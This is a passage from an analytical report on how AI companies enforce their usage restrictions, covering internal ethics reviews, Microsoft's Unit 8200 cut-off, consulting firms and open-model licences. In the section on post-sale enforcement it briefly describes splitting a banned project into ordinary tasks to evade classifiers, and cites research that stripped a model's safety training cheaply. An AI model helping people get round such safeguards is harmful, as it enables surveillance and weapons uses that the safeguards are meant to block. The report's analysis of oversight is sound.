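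None of the four companies reversed its change. Dropping a ban hurt the companies, but from 2024 onward the harm was too small to deter them when the ban stood in the way of large government contracts. It may have been enough to deter them earlier, when the contracts were smaller and most of the industry avoided them. Google kept its exclusions for nearly seven years.

The fact that Google and OpenAI deleted their old rules is also some evidence that the rules had an effect, since a company has little reason to invite bad headlines by removing words that have none. Google may instead have wanted to stop critics from quoting its principles against contracts it had already signed, such as Nimbus, but even then the principles had been causing it some trouble.

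The consequences of deleting a restriction also depend partly on the company. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google afterwards shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Some staff didn't know about the 2026 deal because Google had never clearly announced it. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have accepted similar terms, so an engineer who leaves Google over military work has fewer large AI employers to go to.

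## Internal reviews that approve or reject products and deals

In a sensitive-use review, a panel or specialist team inside a company checks a proposed product or deal that carries ethical risk. Reviewers can reject work that no public rule forbids. Google, for example, left the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest after an ethics review, though it had already deleted its ban on weapons work. Reviewers can also approve work that a stricter reader of the rules would have stopped.

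### How a review works at Microsoft

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), filed under a voluntary international reporting scheme, separates "restricted uses", which the company's written rules limit, from "sensitive uses", which staff must report for review. Only the restricted uses resemble bans, since a sensitive use can go ahead if the reviewers are satisfied with the safeguards.

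A project is sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The examples in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) include software that decides who gets healthcare first and cameras in public places that could restrict the right to assemble. Because misuse counts, a salesperson can't skip the review on the strength of a client's promise to use the product responsibly.

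A training page, Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, and a policy paper from May 2023, Microsoft's *Governing AI*, describe roughly this sequence:

1. An employee, who may be an engineer or a salesperson, reports the project through a central tool.
2. A "Responsible AI Champ", a colleague with training in the company's AI rules, gathers the facts with the project team and the Office of Responsible AI, and looks for similar past cases.
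3. If past cases don't settle the matter, a panel of specialists in fields such as engineering, human rights and law considers it.
4. The reviewers set conditions for the project or advise the team to drop it.
5. Senior leaders decide cases that are both new in kind and high in impact.

Reviewers can set conditions in addition to Microsoft's general AI standard. They can ask for technical safeguards, training for the system's users, or a narrower product, and they can restrict who may buy it.

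All the reviewers work for Microsoft, and its senior leaders make the final decisions. President Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, who also help run the business, lead the council that oversees the programme. A board committee receives regular updates. Nobody outside the company can veto a project or appeal against an approval. Microsoft publishes yearly case counts and a few case studies, but not the decisions themselves.

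The training page describes a law enforcement agency's request to use face recognition for traffic stops, for prison check-in, and for confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. The panel would not support the traffic stops, because the technology was not mature enough to prevent harm when it made a mistake. It did support a trial inside the prison, on condition that people kept control of the system, staff received training and the agency came back to Microsoft before using it for anything else. A simple count of accepted and rejected deals would miss that the panel gave different answers for different uses of the same technology by the same client.

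### Four decisions at Google, IBM and Microsoft

The best direct evidence that reviews change products is a September 2021 Reuters investigation, available in Claims Journal as *Money, Mimicry and Mind Control*. Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at the three companies about projects their committees had stopped or restricted.

In September 2020 a financial services company asked Google Cloud for AI that would judge people's creditworthiness. Google Cloud expected credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a share. Its deal-review committee, known internally as Lemonaid, had about 20 members, including managers, social scientists and engineers. In October the committee voted unanimously against the project, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

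Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals over the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it also adopted a policy of declining every deal related to creditworthiness until research had made enough progress on the problem of bias. It told the sales team that Google Cloud still hoped to build credit products someday, but the policy ruled out that whole line of business in the meantime.

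Google's decisions about its emotion-reading service allow a rough comparison of the company before and after it set up ethics committees in 2018. In 2015 it released a tool that labeled people in photographs as showing joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Google later planned to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. In 2020 a company-wide panel of senior executives and engineers held back new emotion-reading services, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. A second committee, at Google Cloud, then blocked all 13 additions and put the original four emotions under review.

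Google released a product when it had no committee and blocked an extension of the same product when it had one. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject offers, but public criticism of emotion recognition also grew in those years and might have stopped the extension anyway.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an IBM client wanted face recognition adapted to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI ethics board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined the request. It concluded that manual checks would be good enough and less intrusive, since nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database.

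Microsoft's reviewers eventually approved Custom Neural Voice, which can reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. It helps people who are losing their speech, but it can also be used to fake a politician's phone call. The panel debated it for more than two years and consulted Smith before Microsoft released it fully in February 2021. Customers had to show that the speaker had consented, and a team that included staff trained in the company's AI policy had to approve each purchase.

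| Decision | What the reviewers relied on | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud declines credit scoring | Judgement about bias, which became an internal rule | It isn't clear whether the pause is still in force |
| Google blocks 13 emotion labels | Judgement about culture, following an earlier internal ruling | Google's developer documentation still listed the original four in 2024 |
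| IBM declines fever and mask detection | Judgement about privacy | IBM left general-purpose face recognition altogether |
| Microsoft restricts voice cloning | Judgement about benefits and misuse | By 2023 customers also had to apply for access and state their purpose |

(Claims Journal puts IBM's exit from face recognition six months after its refusal. IBM announced the exit in June 2020, so the gap must have been shorter.)

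None of the four decisions rested on a published ban. Google's 2018 exclusions covered weapons, surveillance and serious harm, and did not mention lending or emotions. The committees applied general values such as fairness and privacy, which affected the outcomes because the committees were responsible for interpreting them and could reject proposals. A company can therefore change its products without a list of forbidden uses, and a list may have little effect if nobody has the job of applying it to deals.

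It is harder to show that ethics decided these cases. American law already forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a biased credit model would have been a legal problem for Google's client and perhaps for Google. The emotion labels may not have worked well. But Google's sales staff wanted the credit business, and in an ordinary sales process they would probably have tried to manage the legal risk before giving up the market. The credit refusal therefore seems the strongest of the four cases. Google had a real buyer and relevant expertise, although it had not yet built the product.

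### Microsoft retires emotion recognition

Microsoft went further than Google in June 2022, when it removed emotion recognition from a face analysis service that customers were already using. Sarah Bird, a product manager for Microsoft's Azure AI services, described this in the announcement as "removing AI classifiers of sensitive attributes". Microsoft also retired the features that guessed people's gender and age. The retired features were closed to new customers immediately, and existing customers had until the end of June 2023 to stop using them.

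Microsoft said the withdrawal was part of bringing its products into line with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook for developers. It pointed out that experts don't agree on what an emotion is, or on how well software can infer one across different regions and groups of people. It kept the technology for limited uses, such as its app that describes the world to blind people.

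Outsiders could check that Microsoft had removed the features, and no law required it to do so. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect only in February 2025. The removal is therefore good evidence that an internal standard can lead a company to withdraw a finished product. It is weaker evidence about non-negotiable pledges, because Microsoft had not previously promised to stay out of emotion recognition. The company also had a commercial reason to stop selling the feature, since the science behind it was weak and it might not do what customers thought it did.

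The standard has also influenced Microsoft's written bans, but in some cases the law came first. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company prepared for the EU's AI Act. Microsoft sent engineering teams a questionnaire to find existing systems that might involve a prohibited practice, added new restricted uses to its internal policies, and expressly banned social scoring in its enterprise code of conduct. At least in that code, the pledge against social scoring therefore resulted from the legal ban and was not an independent restraint.

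### What Microsoft's case counts leave out

Microsoft has released running totals for its sensitive-use reviews since 2023.

| Period | Cases |
|---|---|
| July 2019 to May 2023 | More than 600 |
| Calendar year 2023 | 300 |
| 2019 to the first transparency report, in 2024 | More than 900 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| 2019 to June 2026 | More than 1,900 |

More than half of all cases have arrived since the first transparency report. Much of the growth comes from generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. According to Microsoft, it accounted for nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% of cases involved AI agents or similar systems that act with some independence. Microsoft also put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through a separate check before release that year.

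Nearly 30% of Microsoft's latest sensitive-use cases, or roughly 135 deals, were custom systems for particular customers. About 10% of those deals (13 or 14) were in financial services. These most resemble the credit-scoring request that Google Cloud turned down, but Microsoft doesn't disclose their outcomes.

The reports' accounts of these reviews don't include how many projects the reviewers rejected or changed, or how often senior leaders overruled them. The headline figure would be 450 whether the team approved every project without comment or stopped 100 of them. The totals also leave out projects that staff should have reported but didn't, and ideas that engineers dropped because they expected a refusal. A rising count could mean that Microsoft is building riskier products, that its staff are reporting more conscientiously, or that it is building more products.

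The reports' case studies provide a little evidence. Between 2024 and 2026 the reports presented five products as examples of sensitive-use review, and Microsoft released all five. Copilot Cowork, an office agent that became generally available in June 2026, needs the user's permission before it sends or changes anything. It also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. Smart Impression, which drafts the conclusions of radiology reports, is off by default, and a draft can't enter a patient's record until a radiologist approves it.

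These are real design choices, and Cowork's refusal to rate employees is the sort of limit that a ban on social scoring is supposed to produce. But the case studies don't show what the teams would have built without a review. Hospitals would probably have insisted on a radiologist's approval anyway. Microsoft could make a stronger case by publishing a team's first submitted design alongside the released version.

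### Axon's outside ethics board

Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts in technology, policing and privacy. The board could advise the company but not give it orders.

In 2019 the board's first report concluded that face recognition wasn't reliable enough for body cameras, and Axon accepted the advice. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes chief executive Rick Smith as saying at the time that the technology "raises serious ethical concerns" and also had technical limitations. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), board members claim credit for other changes, including Axon's withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They had an interest in taking credit, but they did so in a statement that criticized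 the company.

The board failed to sway Axon over drones carrying Tasers. In spring 2022, Axon asked for its view of a small trial in which police would use the drones only where they might otherwise fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the trial. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also worked on the controls a responsible trial would need.

On 2 June, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places and surround them with cameras streaming live video. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith to consult the board before announcing the plan, as its operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

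Axon then halted the project. Smith had been defending the drone the week before as a way to save lives, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The timing suggests that the public row, not the private vote, stopped the drone. But members can resign only once, and the resignations left Axon without a board that knew its plans and was willing to embarrass it.

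The council that replaced Axon's board was weaker. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) note in *How to design an AI ethics board* that it gives feedback on a limited number of products. They treat whether decisions are advisory or binding as one of the main questions in designing such a board, and observe that an ethics board usually can't force a company's directors to do anything. Axon's experience supports them, since its earlier board couldn't even enforce the company's promise to consult it.

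Axon's restraint on face recognition lasted until December 2025, when the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that can recognise faces. Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced the trial as a test of whether the technology was feasible. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, and the software looked for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged. The software ran in the background without alerting the officers. Axon and the police said they would delete images that matched none of these people.

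Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a product launch, the Daily Herald reports. Friedman objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert scrutiny. Alberta's privacy commissioner found that Edmonton police had not obtained approval for the trial (Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*).

Axon can argue that it kept its word, because its 2019 objection was partly about accuracy and the technology has since improved. A trial is a reasonable way to find out whether the technology has improved enough. But the people who gave the original advice were no longer there to judge whether Axon had met their concerns, and the company decided that itself. Anthropic would also be making its own judgment if it ever declared autonomous weapons reliable enough.

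Even so, the board probably made a difference for about six years. Edmonton's police said they were the first department to use body cameras with face recognition. If so, no rival had supplied police with the cameras that Axon refused to, which is unusual among the refusals in this field. Rivals may have had technical problems of their own, but Axon is a very large supplier of body cameras, and buyers have a harder time getting around a refusal by a dominant company.

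### Which refusals become public

Companies choose which refusals to talk about. Their own ethics chiefs made the four cases from 2021 public, and they had an incentive to pick examples that made their committees look careful. Critics told Reuters that such committees can't be truly independent and that competition limits how open they can be. In 2019, Smith of Microsoft described face recognition deals that the company had declined, but its spokesman would not name the would-be customers (Claims Journal (2019)), so reporters could not ask them for their version.

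*Governing AI* says that Microsoft "turned down the deal" with a California police department that wanted face recognition for patrols. The training page describes what looks like the same request, but says that Microsoft explained its concerns and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario". Both accounts can be true if the customer gave up after learning that Microsoft wouldn't help, but they give different impressions of how firm one of the industry's best-known refusals was.

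Because companies choose which refusals to disclose, outsiders can't work out how often reviewers refuse. A company that rejects 5 projects a year and one that rejects 100 can give a journalist the same three stories. That doesn't show that the stories are false, and a single genuine refusal is enough to prove that a review can stop a product. Smith also disclosed a less flattering decision in 2019, when he said Microsoft had agreed to supply face recognition to an American prison. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* reports this alongside the company's refusal to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country without political freedom.

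Some refusals would hurt a company if they became known, so the bias doesn't always run in the same direction. Google, for example, did not publicise the ethics review that preceded its exit from the drone-swarm contest. A company that wants more Pentagon contracts has little reason to advertise that its reviewers objected to one. Companies may have kept other refusals quiet to avoid offending a client.

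Leaks and resignations also reveal cases where companies overruled their reviewers. Google's consultant recommended keeping some AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google supplied them anyway. Axon would probably not have published the 8–4 vote against its drone trial itself. This evidence deserves more weight than a company's own examples, though it overrepresents cases that made someone angry enough to speak out.

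Microsoft could settle much of the argument about its reviews by adding to its annual report how many projects its reviewers rejected and how often senior leaders overruled them. It could publish both figures without identifying any customers.

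## Enforcing restrictions on clients after the sale

Before a sale, a company can judge only what the client says it will do, so enforcing restrictions depends on finding out how the client uses the product afterward. Journalists with good sources may know more about that than the company does. Microsoft says it has refused for more than two decades to supply technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers, and Microsoft said it had not known.

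### From the customer check to the cut-off

A vendor usually begins by checking who the client is. It can ask for a company's legal name, owners and country, and for riskier products it can ask about the intended use, as Microsoft has done for face recognition since 2022. These checks catch clients who are on sanctions lists or openly describe a banned purpose, but they miss clients who lie, buy through a reseller or later find a new use for the product. They also do little about a well-known client with an ordinary request, such as an intelligence agency that wants secure storage.

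The contract normally requires the client to follow the vendor's usage policy. This gives the vendor grounds to act on a breach, but somebody has to find the breach first. The contract may also include a flow-down clause, which obliges the client to impose the same restrictions on its own customers and subcontractors. The clause gets weaker with every company in the chain, because the vendor has a contract only with the nearest one. If a reseller's customer breaks the rule, the vendor has to persuade the reseller to act. A company in the middle can also fail to pass the rule on. Wipro leaves its lawyers to define the AI clauses in client contracts, and its policy doesn't require those clauses to include its bans.

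A powerful client may also stop accepting the terms. The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic for more than a year under restrictions it later rejected, according to a federal court ruling described in the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

Once the product is running, the model can refuse a request. A classifier, a separate program that scores requests and answers for signs of a banned use, can also block the request or alert staff. Both can catch a request to name everyone in a photograph of a protest. They are much worse at detecting a banned project that a client has split into ordinary tasks, such as translating single phone calls.

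Classifiers also raise many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose customers send a model 10 million requests a day, and 100 of those serve banned surveillance. A classifier that catches 95% of the banned requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 95 banned requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. The vendor can pay people to review every alert, or it can make the classifier less sensitive and miss more of the surveillance.

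Usage monitoring avoids some of this by looking for patterns across an account, such as thousands of similar searches for named people or a sudden jump in storage. But the amount of data is a poor guide to its purpose, since a broadcaster's archive and an intelligence agency's intercepts are both very large collections of audio. Many business contracts also limit how long the vendor may keep a client's requests and whether its staff may read them.

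An audit can reveal more about a client's purpose, because auditors can read project plans and question the people involved. But the client has to let them in and usually knows when they are coming. An intelligence agency won't open classified files to a supplier's auditors. If the auditors question the vendor's staff instead, what they learn depends on what those staff know and are willing to tell.

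A vendor can stop a client directly by suspending or terminating its service, but only after finding a breach. If the vendor hosts the service, it can disable one subscription or a whole account within minutes, though a client who expects this can copy its data first. The contract may also forbid the vendor from cutting off service, as the Project Nimbus contract reportedly does for Google and Amazon.

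Vendors also have a decent reason to hesitate, because they would have no say over a client that stopped using them. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, argues that companies must be extremely cautious before cutting off a security agency that keeps its data on their servers. He adds that frequent cutoffs might lead agencies to stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones.

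### Why vendors lose sight of their clients

Most of these tools work only if the vendor can see how clients use the product, which depends mainly on whose computers it runs on.

| Where the product runs | What the vendor can usually observe | What the vendor can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own cloud | Requests, answers and account activity, within its privacy terms | Block requests, change the model or close the account |
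| The client's private area of a cloud | Bills, storage totals and which services the client uses | Disable services |
| An isolated network | Whatever the client chooses to report | Withhold updates and future sales |
| A downloaded model | Nothing after the download | Sue, if it hears about the breach |

In a private area of a cloud, the client rents the machines but controls the data on them. If one company made the model and another owns the machines, each sees only part of what happens. Amazon, for instance, rents out other companies' models through its Bedrock service and promises customers that those companies won't receive their prompts.

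Armies and intelligence agencies do classified work on isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet. A model installed there will still refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse, but classifiers run only if the client installs them and leaves them on. The developer can't monitor the system or switch it off from outside, which is one reason OpenAI's Pentagon terms keep its models in the cloud.

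A client who downloads a model can remove even its trained refusals. In *BadLlama*, Gade and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 and left its general abilities intact.

In a May statement on its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government cloud services from other providers. Its reviews therefore did not cover either kind of use.

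Many clients have good reasons to want this privacy. A hospital, for example, shouldn't have to show a software company its patients' records. But the clients best able to watch a whole population or kill people also have the most reason to keep secrets, so they are likely to use the software where the vendor can see the least of what they do.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Unit 8200 is the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to the US National Security Agency. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that the unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, as well as leaked Microsoft documents.

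Unit 8200 could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it defined as suspects, but with Azure it could store the calls of millions. If the report is right, Microsoft's storage helped the unit expand its surveillance from suspects to a population, which is what a ban on mass surveillance is meant to prevent.

The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to find grounds for arresting people in the West Bank. Several also said the system had saved Israeli lives by exposing planned attacks.

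How much Microsoft knew is still in dispute. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella in late 2021 and won his support for a customised, segregated area within Azure, according to +972 Magazine. Engineers from both sides then worked on it together and were in daily contact. The documents also contain an estimate that the partnership would bring Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and could easily have guessed the rest.

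Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, that the work concerned cybersecurity, and that it had never been aware of the surveillance. Staff at headquarters may well have known less than staff in Israel did.

Microsoft had already investigated once. In May 2025, it said that an internal review and fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Together, the two efforts included interviews with dozens of employees. After the August report, the Israeli military said that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

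On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review under the law firm Covington & Burling. The investigators could examine Microsoft's financial records, internal documents, emails and messages, but they did not open the ministry's files. Microsoft president Brad Smith presented this limit as a matter of principle in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, saying that the company promises not to read customers' content in this type of investigation. He thanked The Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

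The business records were enough to support parts of the reporting because they showed that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the story appeared, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled certain subscriptions for a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

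A vendor can therefore enforce a surveillance ban without listening to any recordings, by acting on circumstantial evidence and asking the client for an explanation. But Microsoft already had most of those business records in May, when it found nothing, so it evidently needed someone outside the company to tell it what to look for.

The cut-off covered only some of Microsoft's services, and the Israeli military remained a customer for the rest. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, called it the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter asking Microsoft to suspend any business that contributed to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies. EFF, a digital rights group, complained in May 2026 that Microsoft still hadn't explained exactly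 which services it had suspended.

There is little evidence that the cut-off had much effect on the surveillance. Davies and Abraham reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment. Israeli military officials cited by Berger said that they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not damaged operations. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft also told The Irish Times that the customer had ended up storing the data with another provider (*Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland*, 2025).

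Microsoft may have helped with the move. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint with Ireland's data protection regulator, using internal records from whistleblowers. The council alleges that Microsoft raised the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer, that the transfer began the day after the Guardian story, and that Microsoft opened its review only after the data was gone. Microsoft answered that customers own their data and that the transfer "in no way impeded" its investigation. The second claim is plausible because Microsoft's investigation was never going to open the files, but a regulator with legal powers might have wanted to. If the complaint succeeds, Microsoft could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion based on the revenue it reported that year.

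The pledge gave Microsoft a reason to act, but publicity determined when it did. The unit had reportedly been storing calls since 2022, and the company's terms hadn't stopped it. Employees had been protesting for months, and 60 investors had asked in July for a review of how Microsoft monitored customers' misuse of AI. Without the terms, Microsoft would have had to invent a reason to cut the unit off, and it might have waited for the story to fade instead.

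The case had consequences inside Microsoft. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after an investigation into the subsidiary's work with the ministry, and that Microsoft France would temporarily run the business. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), drawing on Globes, adds that the company had examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about how the ministry used its systems. Davies and Abraham's *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures* (2026) reports that some Tel Aviv employees had felt torn between the company and the military, and that several who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists.

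Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 with a list of changes. It will strengthen its review of national security deals before signing them, recheck its policies when a project or the political situation changes, and let employees report concerns anonymously. It will also re-examine how it handles staff with security clearances from foreign governments. That last change may matter most, because an employee with such a clearance may know what a client is doing but be legally unable to tell headquarters.

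There is no sign that Microsoft has restored the services. The Decoder reports that defence IT units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software. Microsoft's cloud business with Israel remains contentious. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that on 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft's hosting of an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits. The groups also relied on whistleblowers' records.

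### Firms that build to a client's order

A cloud company sells much the same service to everyone, while a consulting or IT-services firm builds what one client orders, often on that client's own machines. The firm therefore knows more than a cloud company about the intended use before delivery, but less about the actual use afterwards. Its engineers read the specification, handle the data and meet the people who will use the system, so they probably know what it is for. Once they hand over the code and leave, the client can change it. In Rotterdam, for example, the city, not Accenture, ran the welfare-fraud model from year to year.

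Wipro has the clearest list of bans among the firms compared here. It forbids staff to use AI to create deepfakes, spread disinformation, score people by protected characteristics, or conduct real-time biometric surveillance without a legal basis. The list doesn't mention weapons, so none of the four bans would rule out building targeting software for a client, although the work might still fail a risk review.

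Wipro also requires the team on every AI project for a client to fill in a questionnaire that classifies the risk and send it to an internal task force before deployment. Developers must audit a system before it goes live and at regular intervals afterwards. Another department does quality checks on client work that involves AI. Employees can report misuse by a client, and the policy protects them from retaliation if they do so in good faith.

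In principle, this is a better safeguard than a list of values. But it starts with a self-assessment by people who want the project to go ahead, so a team that describes a surveillance system as "visitor analytics" might receive little scrutiny. The policy also contains no results, such as how many questionnaires the task force has reviewed, how many projects it has stopped, or any case in which an audit found a banned use.

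Capgemini, a French consulting and IT-services group, shows how a parent company can lose track of what a subsidiary does. Its published ethics code for AI lists qualities such as fairness and privacy but doesn't rule out specific clients or uses. In December 2025 its American subsidiary, Capgemini Government Solutions, won a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people who are in the United States illegally. Payment Expert's *Capgemini’s US company’s ICE contracts lead to its sale* (2026) values the contract at $4.8 million and describes the work as "skip tracing", or finding people whose whereabouts are unknown. Public accounts of the contract don't establish whether it involved AI.

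French politicians and journalists objected to the contract after federal immigration officers had shot dead two US citizens in Minnesota. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, said he had only recently learned of the contract (Fortune, 2026). Washington Technology's *Capgemini to sell U.S. government unit over ICE work* (2026) quotes his explanation that, under US rules for foreign-owned companies that do classified work, the parent company could not see the subsidiary's classified contracts or anything about its technical operations. The rules gave the subsidiary its own board of independent US directors and a separate computer network.

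Capgemini (2026) announced on 1 February 2026 that it would sell the subsidiary because these restrictions prevented it from exercising "appropriate control". It didn't say that the ICE work was wrong.

A parent company cannot enforce an ethics code on work that the law forbids it to see, but Capgemini could have searched the public records where reporters found this contract. The French outlet Observatoire des multinationales reported that the unit had worked for ICE since at least 2007, so the group had almost two decades to notice.

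Selling the unit doesn't stop the work either. The buyer gets the staff, the know-how and presumably any contracts still running, and it may have no ethics code. Capgemini gave up about 0.4% of its revenue, more than many firms have given up over a disputed client, but French political pressure explains the timing better than any commitment on AI does.

McKinsey, the management consultancy, faced a similar row in 2018, when The New York Times revealed that it had done more than $20 million of work for ICE. McKinsey said it had finished the work and would not take on more. It later adopted a rule against serving defence, intelligence, justice and police bodies in undemocratic countries.

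A rule about clients is far easier to check than a rule about uses, because someone only has to compare a name with a list. But it ignores what the client wants. McKinsey's rule would presumably still let the firm work for ICE, an agency of a democracy, and it would block a harmless project to shorten queues at a courthouse in a dictatorship.

None of these firms has published evidence that it checks every engagement against its bans. Wipro comes closest because it requires such a check. An outsider would need to see completed assessments, including some that ended in a refusal, to know whether staff carry out the check.

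### Licences on models that anyone can download

Some developers attach use restrictions to models they give away. The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. In 2022 the developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion released their models under versions of RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024) counted roughly 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023.

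These licences let people copy and change the model but forbid listed uses. The version for Stable Diffusion bans fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, and discrimination based on people's social behaviour or predicted characteristics, which overlaps with social scoring. A flow-down clause requires anyone who passes on the model or a modified copy to include the same bans in the new terms, but there is no vendor at the top who knows the customers.

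Many developers drop restrictive licence terms when they build on a model. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) studied this "license drift" in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, which covers 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. They compared each model's licence with the licences of the applications that used it. In 35.5% of these model-to-application pairs, the application's developer had removed restrictive clauses by releasing the work under a permissive licence, which allows nearly any use.

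That rate covers several kinds of restrictive clause, so the rate for bans on particular uses could be higher or lower. It also counts missing licence terms, not violations, and most of the applications that dropped the terms probably did nothing the original licence forbade. But if every reuse dropped the terms at the same rate, only about 27% of models would still carry them after three steps.

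Removing the text of a restriction doesn't cancel it, because nobody can give away more rights than they have. But a company that downloads the application will see only the permissive licence, so it may break the original restriction without knowing it exists.

The model's developer is the most obvious plaintiff. It could sue for breach of contract, but a user who got the model through intermediaries may never have agreed to the contract, and a developer that gave its model away would struggle to show that it had lost money. The developer could also sue for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software licence can infringe copyright. But that case concerned code written by people, and the law is unsettled on whether copyright protects a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. If it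 doesn't, the developer has to rely on the contract.

People harmed by the use are in a weaker position because they are not parties to the licence. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, tried to get around this problem for ordinary software in 2021, when it sued the television maker Vizio. It argued that people who buy a television can enforce the free software licences on its code because those licences exist partly for their benefit. Someone whom the police track with a downloaded model has bought nothing, so even that argument would be hard to make. They would probably do better with data protection or discrimination law, which apply whatever the licence permits.

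Developers rarely seem to try to enforce use restrictions after the sale. There is no well-known case of a developer suing over a banned use of a downloadable model. Even if Meta had sued the military-linked researchers who adapted Llama, it would have had little prospect of enforcing a judgment in China.

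## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and within a week the government had declared the company a risk to national security. Most companies that keep a ban never learn how a determined client would respond. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove its restrictions, set a deadline and named the penalties in advance, which makes the dispute the clearest test so far of restrictions that a company would not waive.

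### What the Pentagon had bought

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, through the platforms of companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the approvals Anthropic won while its use restrictions were in force, including a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

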